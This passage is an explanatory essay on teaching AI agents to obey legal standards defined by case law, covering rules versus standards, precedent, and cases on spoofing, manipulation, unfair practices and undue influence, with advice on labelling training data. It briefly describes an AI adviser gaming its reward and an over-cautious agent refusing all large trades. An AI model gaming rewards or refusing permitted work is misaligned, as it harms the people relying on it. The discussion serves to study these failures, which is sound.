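# Teaching AI agents to respect prohibitions whose limits are set by case law

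## What makes a prohibition depend on case law?

Legislatures and regulators can fix what a prohibition covers before anyone acts, often with a number. They can also forbid something in general words, such as "manipulation" or "unfair practices", and leave courts and officials to work out what the words mean as cases arise. The difference matters to anyone building an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders or negotiating, rather than only producing text. A programmer can write a numerical limit into the agent's software, but a general word offers nothing so definite, and much of what is known about its limits comes from past decisions.

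US commodity markets have prohibitions of both sorts. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a commodity at a set price on a later date, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator, caps the number of these contracts a speculator may hold. *CFTC Finalizes New Limits* (Neeley, 2020) reported that the commission had decided to raise the cap for corn, wheat and soybean futures from 600 contracts to 1,200 in the spot month, when the contracts come due for delivery (official text in CFTC, *Position Limits for Derivatives*, 2021). Some caps fall on a schedule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 150* (2021), one drops from 600 contracts to 300 and then to 200 as trading nears its end, with each step taking effect at the close of a particular day. A trader can tell whether the next purchase would break the limit by counting contracts,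 and software can do this before the order is sent.

The same trader is subject to *Title 7* of the U.S. Code, which makes it a felony to "manipulate or attempt to manipulate the price of any commodity" in interstate commerce. The penalty is a fine of up to $1,000,000, up to ten years in prison, or both. The section does not define manipulation. Any large purchase of wheat tends to push up its price, and most large purchases are lawful, so affecting the price cannot be enough to make a purchase a crime. The trader has to read decided cases to find out what else is required.

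Legal theorists call a prohibition like the position limit a rule and one like the ban on manipulation a standard. An open-textured standard is a prohibition written in general words, and how it applies to many situations is unsettled until someone decides a case.

### Open texture

The phrase "open texture" comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who first presented the idea in his 1945 paper "Verifiability" (*Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument*, 2023). William Kneale suggested it as a translation of a German expression that means roughly "porosity of concepts". *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (Ben-Yami, 2025) traces the idea further back, to Ludwig Wittgenstein. Waismann was writing about ordinary descriptive words. People define "gold" only as precisely as they need to tell it from other metals. If a creature that looked and purred like a cat later grew to a gigantic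 size, it would be unclear whether it was still a cat. No definition can rule out every such doubt in advance. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness, because a word can be clear in every case so far and still be unclear in the next.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law, with an example that lawyers still argue about. His chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), discusses a rule that no vehicle may enter the park. Cars, buses and motorcycles are plainly vehicles. Bicycles, roller skates and airplanes share some features of these plain cases but lack others. In a 1958 essay, Hart had called the plain cases the "core" of a rule and the doubtful ones its "penumbra".

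Hart argues that better drafting would not remove the penumbra, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their own aim is partly unsettled. Whoever wrote the park rule had decided that quiet justified excluding real cars, but had never weighed quiet against children's enjoyment of electric toy cars. When a child brings one to the park, an official has to do that weighing for the first time. The official asks whether the toy resembles the plain cases closely enough in the respects that matter, which depend partly on the rule's purpose. Hart says the answer can be reasonable and still be a choice. A drafter could try to avoid that choice by defining a vehicle in advance as, say, anything with wheels and a motor, but the rule would then cover things that no sensible person would want to exclude.

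Lon Fuller, a Harvard legal theorist, thought even the core less secure than this. He imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck in working order on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. In ordinary speech, the truck is a vehicle. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller meant nobody can tell whether a rule applies, even in an apparently plain case, without knowing its purpose. Hart and Fuller can still agree that a commuter may not drive through the park, but they disagree about whether the word "vehicle" is enough to establish that. Their disagreement matters for any system that learns a prohibition from surface features, because a truck on a pedestal has nearly all the features of a truck on a path.

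Rules have doubtful edges too. The position limit covers speculative holdings, so somebody must decide whether a particular holding is speculation or a genuine hedge, which offsets a risk in the holder's business. Even speed limits can be applied in different ways. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) recounts an experiment in which fifty-two programmers each wrote software to enforce them. Run on the same driving data, the programs differed significantly in the number and type of citations they issued. Standards, in turn, have plain cases. Hart gives the example of a requirement that an industry charge a "fair rate", under which a price that holds the public to ransom for a vital service is clearly unfair. Standards differ from rules because they leave more ordinary conduct between the extremes.

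### Before or after the act

In an economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by whether the law gets its content before or after people act. The lawmaker decides a rule's content in advance. For example, someone at the CFTC had to study grain markets and settle on 1,200. A court or other adjudicator gives a standard its content when judging past conduct.

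Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. The federal limit for natural gas is 2,000 contracts in the spot month, but a trader must add up physically settled contracts across all exchanges and the swaps market, count cash-settled ones separately for each exchange, and observe a further limit of 2,000 for certain swaps. This is complex, but it is still a rule because traders could read all of it before they traded. The ban on manipulation is only a few words long, and most of what it prohibits is decided after the trading.

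The choice between a rule and a standard also determines who does the work. Rules usually take more work to create, while standards usually take more work to use, both for the person deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who later judges the act. As a simplified comparison, suppose a rule takes *F* more work to draft than a standard, and each later decision takes *s* less work because people can look the answer up. Over *n* decisions the rule saves *ns*, so it takes less work overall when *ns* exceeds *F*. If thousands of traders face the same question every day, a numerical limit soon saves more work than it took to set. For a peculiar situation that may arise once or never, working out the answer in advance is probably a waste.

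People may also be more likely to follow a rule than a standard, whose content is settled only after they act. Kaplow argues that this happens when they can more easily determine how the rule applies to what they plan to do. But rules are blunt. A speculator with 1,201 contracts breaks the grain limit even if the holding is harmless, while another with 900 complies with it and may still be manipulating the price. This is one reason a legislature might want a general ban as well as a numerical limit.

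Hart uses negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others, to illustrate the position of someone subject to a standard. Everyone can name typical precautions, such as stopping to look where traffic is likely. Beyond those, people must decide for themselves how to balance the risk to others against the burden of avoiding it, and they may learn only afterwards, from a court, what the standard required. Some legislatures reduce this uncertainty by having an agency specify what counts as a "fair rate" or a "safe system" before anyone faces a penalty. Where no agency does so, courts specify what the standard requires case by case.

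### How a decision becomes a precedent

A precedent is an earlier decision that later courts must or may follow in similar cases, depending on the courts involved. In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, a higher court's decisions generally bind the courts below it. A trial judge's ruling usually binds nobody outside the case, though other judges may find it persuasive.

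Precedents teach by example, and Hart compares this with a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son to watch how to behave. The boy has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses, how slowly he does it, or where he puts the hat afterwards. He can do so because he already knows a good deal about churches and what adults care about. If his father had said "every man must take off his hat", he would have known from the words which part mattered.

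The statements in a judgment do not all have the same legal force. Suppose a court fines a woman who rode an electric scooter along the park's paths at 25 kilometres an hour. The court first makes findings of fact, such as that the motor was running, she was going at that speed and people were walking nearby. These findings establish only what she did, so the next defendant can dispute the evidence about his own ride. The court then rules that a motorised scooter ridden on the paths is a "vehicle". This legal proposition, on which the result rests, is the holding, and it can bind later courts. English lawyers call it the *ratio decidendi*. The judge may add that a child's push scooter would be a different matter. Because the case did not involve a push scooter, that remark is *obiter dictum*, something said in passing, which later judges may respect but need not follow.

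A reader who knows the holding can still doubt how far it reaches, because the decisive fact could have been the motor, the speed or the people on foot. According to Hart, there is no single method for extracting the rule from a precedent and no single correct way to word it. A later court faced with a disabled visitor on a mobility scooter may reach the opposite result by finding a relevant difference between the cases, which lawyers call distinguishing. Nobody can list in advance all the differences that might count. Another court may widen the precedent by dropping the motor from the rule, so that it also covers pedal bicycles. Both courts can do this while still being bound by the first decision.

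Hart thinks there is little doubt about what the great majority of decided cases stand for, and that English courts have built up from such cases a large body of rules as definite as any statute. After the scooter judgment, a second rider on the same sort of scooter at the same speed is a settled case, meaning that existing precedents determine the outcome. The mobility scooter is an unsettled case until a court rules on it, because either outcome would be consistent with the precedents. Each new decision settles some situations that were unsettled, and to that extent a standard comes to work like a rule for everyone who acts later.

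However, the cases that reach a court are unrepresentative, because hardly anyone litigates clear questions such as whether a car is a vehicle. Schauer quotes the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who wrote in 1930 that litigated cases bear the same relation to the underlying mass of disputes as "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" does to normal life. Someone who learned the park rule only from law reports would see many borderline cases, such as scooters, and almost no clear ones, such as cars.

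### Agents, training and labels

Earlier legal writing on computers that obey the law mostly assumed that programmers would translate a few legal constraints into code. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that agents should refuse to break the law for the people they serve, points out that this assumption is out of date because current AI models can read statutes and judgments directly and reason about them. The paper counts a system as an agent only if it is as competent as a human expert at tasks done on a computer, but the problem of open-textured standards arises for any system that can place an order, even a much weaker one.

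Developers shape such systems largely through training. In training by examples, the developer gives a model many inputs, each with a desired output, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the desired ones. In training by reward, usually called reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a score for each, which can come from a person, a program or another AI model. The system then changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe the usual practice for systems such as ChatGPT and Claude: people and AI models evaluate outputs against a list of specifications, typically written by the developer, and repeated rounds of training bring the outputs closer to it.

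Neither method can cover every situation the agent will meet. Nay describes the training material as combinations of a state of the world, an action, and a value for taking that action in that state. Developers can supply only a small part of the possible combinations, so the agent has to generalise to the rest, as the boy in church does, and it may do so badly. Nay imagines an artificial financial adviser rewarded according to the probability that a client retires with a comfortable minimum of wealth. The adviser makes her rich on paper, in assets that she cannot sell without destroying their price. The reward didn't account for whether she could sell the assets, and a reward that leaves out part of a prohibition could lead to a similar failure.

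To teach a prohibition by either method, a developer needs examples of conduct labeled "lawful" or "unlawful." For the grain limit, a program can invent a million positions and label each one correctly by comparing it with 1,200, including as many as the developer wants at 1,199 and 1,201. No such program exists for manipulation. Somebody with authority must have decided a similar case, or an expert must predict what a court would decide. The labeled examples closest to the line between lawful and unlawful conduct are the hardest to get.

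A trained agent can then make two kinds of error. Under-compliance is doing what the prohibition forbids. Over-compliance is refusing or avoiding conduct that the prohibition allows, as when a trading agent turns down every large order because some large orders have been manipulative. A test that measures only under-compliance will give a perfect score to an agent that never trades. Identifying either error requires a right answer to compare the agent's conduct with. An unsettled case does not yet have one, so a tester who labels it is predicting how a court would rule.

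Teaching an agent to respect an open-textured standard therefore raises two questions. The first is whether judgments, enforcement records and official guidance can supply the labels, even though courts and agencies wrote them to resolve disputes and warn the public. The second is how to check the line the agent has learned, especially where no court has yet drawn one.

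## Where have courts drawn the line on market manipulation, unfair practices and undue influence?

Court decisions can supply labels only where they have settled a question, and they have settled more in some fields than in others. In US commodity markets, the outcome depends largely on what a trader wanted to happen to an order. Whether a business practice is unfair under US law depends on what happens to consumers, regardless of what the business wanted. In disputes over undue influence, judges look at how one person persuaded another and at the other person's condition at the time. Any of these prohibitions could apply to an agent that trades, sells or negotiates.

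### Spoofing

In 2010 Congress added a narrower prohibition, against "spoofing", alongside the general ban on manipulation. Unlike the general ban, it came with a definition: "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A bid is an order to buy, an offer is an order to sell, and execution is when somebody trades against the order. The definition is almost a rule, but it depends on the trader's intent, which an exchange's log doesn't record. Traders cancel orders all day for innocent reasons, and a cancelled order looks the same in the log whether the trader planned to cancel it from the start or decided to half a second later.

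The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) explains how the regulator intends to apply the definition of spoofing. Most importantly, it specifies the scienter, or state of mind, required for a violation. A spoofer must intend to cancel, and recklessness is not enough. Recklessness is enough under a companion provision covering the closing period, when exchanges set settlement prices. The CFTC takes recklessness to mean a departure from ordinary care so great that the trader can hardly have been unaware of it. Someone who recklessly floods the market just before the close may therefore violate the closing-period provision without spoofing. Applying either state of mind to software is a separate difficulty.

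Trading firms and exchanges had asked the CFTC for firmer limits. Some wanted it to exempt any order that another trader could have accepted, however briefly, or any order that had partly filled. Others wanted it to require an intent to mislead. The CFTC granted none of these requests. One trade association gave the example of a trader who orders more than she needs, to be sure of covering a hedge, and cancels the rest once she has enough. Under the guidance, she has not committed a violation if she cancelled as part of a good-faith attempt to trade. Officials will judge her good faith from market conditions, her pattern of trading and how her orders filled. Even a single order can be a violation if the trader had the prohibited intent.

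The guidance also lists four kinds of conduct that may be spoofing: overloading an exchange's quotation system, delaying other people's trades, creating a false appearance of market depth, and pushing the price artificially up or down. These are mostly defined by the trader's purpose, which a program given only the orders would have to infer.

In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the first criminal conviction under the provision. Coscia had commissioned two programs that traded futures for about ten weeks from August 2011. In one copper trade, his software first offered to sell five contracts at 32755, slightly above the market price. It then placed large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750. Demand seemed to be rising, and the five contracts sold at 32755. The software then reversed the process, bidding for five contracts at 32750 and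 placing offers to sell 184 contracts, first at 32770 and then at 32765. The price fell, Coscia bought his five contracts, and the software cancelled the large offers.

All this took about two-thirds of a second and gained one tick, the smallest amount the price can move, on five contracts. But the software did it tens of thousands of times and made Coscia $1.4 million. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

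Coscia's defence was that his large orders were real. Anyone could have traded against them, and some people did. On appeal, the judges had to ask whether a rational jury could have found that he already meant to cancel the large orders when he placed them. They relied partly on his trading record:

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% of his large orders | 35.61% of his small orders |
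| Orders that filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% of his large orders | About 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order size relative to average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other market participants |

These figures would not have been enough by themselves. Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and cancelling an order is not in itself a crime. The design of his software was stronger evidence. Its designer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The software cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually some milliseconds, or once the small order had filled, or as soon as anyone traded against part of a large one. Many honest orders also expire after a set time, but a trader who wants to buy has little reason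 to cancel because a seller has appeared. Coscia did not program his small orders to cancel when someone traded against them.

The Seventh Circuit contrasted Coscia's orders with two lawful kinds. A stop-loss order is an instruction to a broker to sell once the price reaches a certain level, and a fill-or-kill order lapses unless it executes in full immediately. Either may go unexecuted, but the trader wants it to execute if the conditions are met. Coscia objected that his software also cancelled orders only under certain conditions. The judges answered that he had always intended to cancel the large orders, whatever the conditions, and had used them only to shift the price.

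The court did not turn any of the figures in the case into a threshold. The judges held that no single piece of evidence necessarily establishes spoofing, so a trader who fills 5% of her large orders cannot conclude that she is safe. They also found that Coscia's conduct was well within the core of the prohibition. A defendant whose conduct is clearly prohibited cannot object that the law is vague for other people, so the court did not have to decide how the law applies to less clear cases. Peikin and Tunis (2018) argue in *When Is a Bid or Offer a 'Spoof'?* that the definition was still vague after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

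### Bids that were meant to trade

The following year, the CFTC lost a case under the general ban on manipulation. It had sued Donald Wilson and his trading firm, DRW Investments, in November 2013 over a futures contract based on interest-rate swaps. Few people traded the contract, so the clearing house set its daily price partly from the bids open in the last minutes of trading. DRW held a large position that gained when this price rose. Day after day, it bid above the going price in those minutes, and few if any sellers accepted. According to Law360's *United States Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Wilson et al*, the CFTC accused the firm of making $20 million unlawfully.

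DRW did want the price to rise. But it had also worked out that a quirk in how the contract paid out made it worth more than both the clearing house's figure and DRW's own bids, so the firm would have been glad if a seller had accepted one.

Judge Richard Sullivan, who heard the case in New York without a jury, ruled for the defendants in 2018. To prove manipulation, the CFTC had to show that DRW could influence the price, that the price was artificial, that DRW caused it to be artificial and that DRW specifically intended to do so. Attempted manipulation requires only the intent and some act in furtherance of it. The law firm Skadden (2018) summarises the CFTC's theory as the claim that trading intended to influence a price is illegitimate in itself and makes the price "artificial" by definition. On that theory, the agency would hardly need to prove artificiality separately once it had shown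 intent. Sullivan rejected that theory. He wrote that "it is not illegal to be smarter than your counterparties in a swap transaction" and found that DRW, which understood the contract better, had a legitimate economic rationale for its bids.

The two cases came out differently because DRW wanted its orders to execute at the stated price and Coscia did not. Fill rates would not have revealed this difference, because hardly any of DRW's bids traded either. A recogniser (a trained model that scores how much a course of conduct resembles prohibited examples) could easily confuse the two if it saw only orders and fills. It would also need information about what the trader thought the contract was worth and what would have happened if somebody had accepted.

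The cases also rest on different provisions, so they do not define the limits of a single prohibition. For spoofing, the intent to cancel is enough, and prosecutors need not show any effect on the price. In its guidance, the CFTC declined to interpret the spoofing provision as requiring manipulative intent. For manipulation under the older ban, the artificial price is central. A trader could in principle be guilty of one and innocent of the other. An agent that learned from Wilson that bids with a sound economic reason are lawful would know something about manipulation, but it would still need to be told not to place bids it intends to cancel.

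Wilson also does not settle the law of manipulation. It is a trial judge's ruling that no higher court has reviewed, because the CFTC decided in February 2019 not to appeal. Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018), another law firm's memo, says it is unclear how the reasoning applies to an anti-manipulation provision that Congress added in 2010. The ruling also conflicts with several settlements in which, according to Skadden, the CFTC had treated trading as attempted manipulation whenever the trader meant to affect a settlement price, even if the same trades served as a hedge. An agent that hedges near the close partly to influence the settlement price therefore has a judgment on its side and several settlements against it, which are very different kinds of evidence.

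### Unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice can be unfair without being deceptive. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC explained that an injury to consumers makes a practice unfair only if the injury is substantial, it is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition, and consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. Congress wrote this test into section 5(n) of the FTC Act in 1994. The section also covers injury that has not happened yet, since the practice must cause or be likely to cause serious harm, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's copy of the statute.

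The test does not depend on the business's state of mind, so an honest company can violate the rule with a carelessly made product, while a malicious one may not if its customers can easily leave.

FTC v. Neovi, which a federal appeals court decided in the agency's favour in 2010, shows how all three parts apply. Neovi ran a website on which users could create checks and send them by post or email. It did little to find out whether users had any right to draw on the bank accounts named on the checks, and thieves used it to take money from other people's accounts. Over about six years, users whose accounts the company later froze for fraud drew more than $400 million in checks. The injury was substantial. Most victims could not have avoided it, because they had never dealt with the website and learned of it only when money left their accounts. The convenience for honest users did not outweigh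 losses on that scale. Neovi argued that the thieves had caused the harm, but the court held that the company had caused it too, by creating and delivering checks it had not verified.

Seven years later the agency failed to meet the first part of the test. It had sued D-Link, a maker of internet routers and cameras, over security flaws that could have let strangers into people's home networks. In 2017 a federal trial judge in California dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not alleged that any consumer had lost money or that anyone had accessed a consumer's private data. The judge thought the agency had described only a possibility of injury. He allowed it to amend the claim, but it instead continued with its claims that D-Link had misled customers about security, and settled in 2019.

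Both companies had left weaknesses that thieves could exploit, but in Neovi's case there was proof that thieves had done so. A business can still break the law by ignoring a flaw that nobody has exploited, since the statute covers likely injury. The two cases leave largely unsettled how likely the injury must be. D-Link is weak evidence on this point because the judge ruled on the FTC's complaint without hearing evidence about how dangerous the flaws were.

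A court can also rule against an agency without deciding whether the conduct was lawful. In LabMD v. FTC (2018), a medical laboratory had exposed a file on about 9,300 patients through file-sharing software. The FTC found its security unfair and ordered it to set up a reasonable programme. An appeals court assumed for the sake of argument that the practice was unfair, but threw out the order because it named no particular act that the laboratory had to stop, so no court could tell whether it had complied. It would therefore be wrong to label LabMD's conduct "lawful" because the agency lost. A developer who simply instructs an agent to "act reasonably" creates a similar problem, because a tester can't tell whether the agent has complied.

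### Undue influence

Undue influence began as a ground for setting aside an agreement. A court that finds it releases the weaker party, even if nobody committed an offence. An agent that negotiates should still treat it much like a prohibition, and should not obtain consent in a way that would lead a court to set the agreement aside.

A much-cited American account of undue influence is the California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, resigned the day after police arrested him on charges of homosexual activity, which a court dismissed the next month. By his account, he had not slept for 40 hours when the district superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment. They told him they had his best interests at heart and there was no time to consult a lawyer. They also said the district would keep the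 matter quiet if he resigned at once, but would otherwise dismiss him and publicise the arrest.

The court looked for two things, a person unusually open to pressure and another who applied too much of it. Exhaustion or grief can be enough for the first, even if it soon passes. For the second, the judges listed seven signs that tend to accompany what they called overpersuasion:

- discussing the deal at an unusual or inappropriate time
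- completing it in an unusual place
- insisting that it be finished at once
- placing extreme emphasis on the bad consequences of delay
- using several persuaders against one person
- the absence of outside advisers on the weaker side
- telling the person there is no time to consult a lawyer or financial adviser

The judges said persuasion may be excessive if "a number of these elements" occur together, but they did not say how many are enough. They drew the list from older cases. In one, a broker arrived at a woman's house at one in the morning with four other people and a commission agreement, and told her the whole deal would collapse unless she signed then and there. In another, four of a dead man's relatives persuaded his pregnant widow, within days of the funeral, to sign away her share of his estate.

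The most useful passage for anyone building a test describes how the district could have properly asked for the same resignation. A day or two later, the superintendent could have called Odorizzi to his office during business hours, shown him the law on suspension, explained that the district was considering charges, and mentioned resignation as an alternative. He could then have told Odorizzi to consult anyone he liked and come back the next day. The California Court of Appeal thought a complaint of excessive pressure would have been extremely unlikely in that case. Comparing this version with what happened isolates the features that matter, because the request and the threatened consequence are the same in both, and nearly everything that differs is on the list of seven signs.

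Both examples in this pair need some care when used as labels. The office meeting never happened, so the judges' remarks about it are *obiter dicta*. The trial court dismissed the claim about the apartment visit before hearing any evidence. The appeal court decided only that Odorizzi's story, if true, could amount to undue influence, and expressed no opinion on whether he should win.

They also rejected his claim of duress, because duress requires an unlawful threat and the officials had a legal duty to start proceedings. An agent that screened each of its messages for falsehoods and unlawful threats could therefore pass every check and still overpersuade somebody. Ordinary salesmanship is allowed, though. A woman who buys a dress on impulse after the saleswoman has "used all her wiles" must keep it, and so must a man who buys desert land after hearing it praised as the next Palm Springs.

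English courts put more weight on the relationship between the parties. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided a group of appeals together. The typical claimant was a wife who had agreed that the family home should secure her husband's business debts. When the business failed and the bank tried to repossess the house, she argued that he had pressured her into the agreement. Direct evidence of what happens between spouses is hard to get, so the law helps the claimant with a presumption.

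According to Mitchell's summary of Lord Nicholls's opinion in *First thoughts on RBS v Etridge* (2001), a claimant who relies on the presumption of undue influence must show a relationship of trust and confidence, and a transaction that calls for explanation because it is hard to account for unless somebody influenced her unduly. The other side must then disprove undue influence. Lord Nicholls insisted on the second condition because otherwise every gift from a child to a parent would be suspect. He did not think that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts ordinarily calls for explanation, since her own fortunes usually depend on the business. A large risk to the weaker party is therefore not enough to raise the presumption.

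The bank, by contrast, had not pressured anybody, and it could not know what the couple had said to each other at home. The Lords gave it something close to a rule. As the study site LawTeacher explains, a bank is "put on inquiry" when one partner offers security for a loan that benefits only the other. It can protect itself by making sure that a solicitor privately advises the partner offering the security. The bank does not have to decide whether the other partner applied pressure. An agent in a similar position could follow the same procedure without having to decide that either.

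The earlier cases left open how to treat loans that benefit both partners unequally. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) adds the UK Supreme Court's June 2025 decision in Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank to the leading cases. A couple had borrowed jointly, and about a tenth of the money paid off the man's own debts. The Court of Appeal had looked at the loan as a whole and treated it as ordinary joint borrowing. The Supreme Court held that a bank is on inquiry whenever more than a trivial part of such a loan pays one partner's debts. If someone had labelled a bank's conduct "lawful" in 2024 based on the Court of Appeal's reasoning, the label would have been wrong a year later.

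In consumer law, the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) forbids traders to use undue influence. It defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, with or without physical force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The pressure must also be likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

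The factors that courts must consider, listed in Better Regulation's *Use of harassment, coercion and undue influence* (2005), overlap with the Californian list. They include timing, location, persistence, threatening language and burdensome obstacles, such as those a company might put in front of a customer who wants to leave. Exploiting a serious misfortune also counts, but only if the trader knows about it. Odorizzi's exhaustion would count under that heading only if his visitors knew about it.

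In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice considered a milder form of the hurry that had worried the Californian judges. Orange Polska, a Polish telephone company, sent couriers to customers who had agreed to a contract online or by phone. Customers had to sign in front of the courier, without time to study the standard terms at leisure. Poland's consumer authority regarded this as aggressive in itself. The court held that it was not, provided that the customer had been able to see the terms beforehand. The answer would be different if the courier added pressure, for example by warning that customers who delayed would get worse terms, or by mentioning that an unsigned contract might earn the courier a bad evaluation at work.

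### Facts an agent could observe

The table below lists the facts on which these decisions depended. An agent can "observe" a fact if its own plans and the information in front of it would let it know that fact when choosing.

| Field | Fact that mattered | Towards a violation | Away from a violation | Could an agent observe it before acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Whether the trader wants the order to execute | Software withdrew large orders as soon as anyone traded against them | Stop-loss and fill-or-kill orders | Yes, if its plan states when it will cancel; otherwise someone must infer it |
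| Spoofing | Record of fills and cancellations | 0.08% of large orders filled, against 35.61% of small ones | One order size with one cancellation rate | Only for its past orders |
| Manipulation | Economic reason for the price | A price the trader intends to be artificial | Bids below the trader's own estimate of value | Partly: it can record its valuation, but cannot know whether a judge will accept it |
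| Unfair practices | Substantial injury | Large losses to fraud | A flaw with no alleged loss or intrusion | Partly: it can see past complaints but must forecast new harm |
| Unfair practices | Whether consumers could avoid the injury | Victims had never dealt with the website | Customers who have clear notice and an easy way out | Often |
| Unfair practices | Benefits to consumers or competition | Convenience far smaller than the losses | Benefits that outweigh the injury | Rarely with any precision |
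| Undue influence | Time, place, deadlines, number of persuaders, access to advice | A visit to the apartment and a demand to resign at once | An office meeting with a night to think and freedom to consult a lawyer | Yes, and it controls most of them |
| Undue influence | The other person's weakness or distress | Forty hours without sleep after an arrest | No unusual vulnerability | Only if the person mentions it or it shows |
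| Undue influence | Trust between the parties, and a transaction that calls for explanation | A large, otherwise inexplicable gift to a trusted adviser | A modest gift, or an ordinary guarantee of a spouse's business debts | The terms, yes; the relationship, only in part |
| Undue influence (EU) | Pressure that limits an informed decision | A courier's warning that delay will mean worse terms | Signing in front of a courier after a chance to see the terms | Yes for its own words; the effect on the consumer is a forecast |

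## What do judgments, settlements and guidance tell a learner?

Courts write only a small share of the official documents that describe alleged misconduct. By 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission had issued more than 170 privacy complaints, and Solove and Hartzog (2014) found that only one had led to a judicial opinion. Companies settled nearly all the others. A developer who wants thousands of labelled examples will therefore look beyond judgments to settlements, complaints and official guidance. These documents differ in who wrote them, whom they bind, and whether they ever describe conduct that the law allows.

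### What each record establishes

The table ranks the main types of US record by how firmly they establish that particular conduct was lawful or unlawful.

| Record | Who speaks | Whom it binds | Examples it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment after trial | A judge, sometimes after a jury's verdict | The parties; an appeal court's holding also binds lower courts | Both, but more reliably unlawful conduct |
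| Ruling on a motion to dismiss | A judge who assumes that the alleged facts are true | The parties; an appeal court's holding also binds lower courts | Both, as hypothetical cases |
| Consent order | The agency and the company together | The company that signed it | Allegedly unlawful conduct |
| Complaint | The agency | Nobody | Allegedly unlawful conduct |
| No-action or closing letter | Usually the agency's staff | At most the staff who issued it | Conduct that officials left alone |
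| Guidance with hypothetical examples | The agency | Usually nobody, though courts may find it persuasive | Both, invented by officials |

A judgment after trial ranks highest because a judge or jury has weighed evidence from both sides, but it is better evidence of violations than of lawful conduct. Prosecutors had to prove every element of spoofing to convict Coscia, whereas a defendant can win because one element is missing or the evidence is weak. In an ordinary civil case, the agency must show that a violation is more likely than not, so a judge who puts the chance at 45% has to rule for the defendant. A developer who labelled that conduct "lawful" would be ignoring the 45% chance that it was a violation. The DRW judgment is more useful than a jury's acquittal, which comes with no explanation, because Judge Sullivan explained why he thought the firm's bids were legitimate.

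On a motion to dismiss, the defendant argues that the claim would fail even if everything in the complaint were true. A learner can still use the ruling although the facts are unproven, because even an invented situation is usable if its label is right. A dismissal means that the facts as alleged do not amount to a violation, while a decision to let the claim continue means that they could. The training example must reproduce the allegations exactly and preserve their omissions. The D-Link ruling depended on the absence of any alleged loss or intrusion, so summarising it as "insecure cameras are lawful" would leave out the decisive fact.

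FTC complaints and consent orders describe what the agency considers unlawful, so they supply almost no lawful examples. The FTC can issue a complaint once it has "reason to believe" that somebody is breaking the law, which is well short of proof. The company's signature gives a consent order a little more weight, but the order mostly covers what the company must do in future. Chris Wolf, then a privacy lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told Solove and Hartzog that orders sometimes reflect what the FTC regards as best practice, so a developer who turned every term of an order into a prohibition would teach an agent to over-comply. The complaint is a better source for a description of the conduct itself.

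In a no-action letter, officials tell a company that they will not recommend enforcement action against it for a specific plan. At the CFTC, such a letter binds only the division that issued it, and only the company that received it may rely on it. A closing letter ends an investigation, but the FTC usually warns in its letters that closing the file does not mean that no violation occurred. The staff may have run out of time, or the company may have fixed the problem. Both kinds of letter are weak evidence that conduct was lawful, but they are among the few records of conduct that officials examined and left alone, since most investigations that end without action leave no public record.

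Guidance has the least authority of these records, but it may offer the best examples of lawful conduct, because officials can invent a case to address the point people are unsure about. The CFTC did this with the hedger who orders more than she needs. Other guidance is less definite. In a 2007 booklet on data security, the FTC recommended firewalls, strong passwords and encryption without stating that the law required any of them, so the booklet does not establish that a business without encryption has broken the law.

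### Whether settlements can work like precedents

Legally, a consent order is a contract between the FTC and one company, but Solove and Hartzog argue that in practice the FTC's privacy orders work much like common law. Lawyers read each new order closely, as Wolf did as soon as each one came out, and warn their clients to expect trouble if they do the same thing. Solove and Hartzog also find that the FTC's demands grew from case to case in a predictable way, as judge-made law does. They were answering critics such as the legal scholar Michael Scott, who had described the agency's data-security cases as "seemingly filed at random".

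A common-law judge, however, chooses between two sides that are both trying to win. A company that settles has stopped trying, and Solove and Hartzog list several good reasons it may have for doing so even if it thinks it is innocent. Fighting is expensive, while most companies that settle privacy charges pay nothing. A company that settles also need not admit wrongdoing. When they wrote, if a company fought the charges before the agency and then appealed, the court would defer to the FTC's reading of the statute, but the Supreme Court abandoned that kind of deference in 2024. Of the 154 orders they analysed, 86 had twenty-year terms, but a company may well prefer two decades of audits to a lawsuit.

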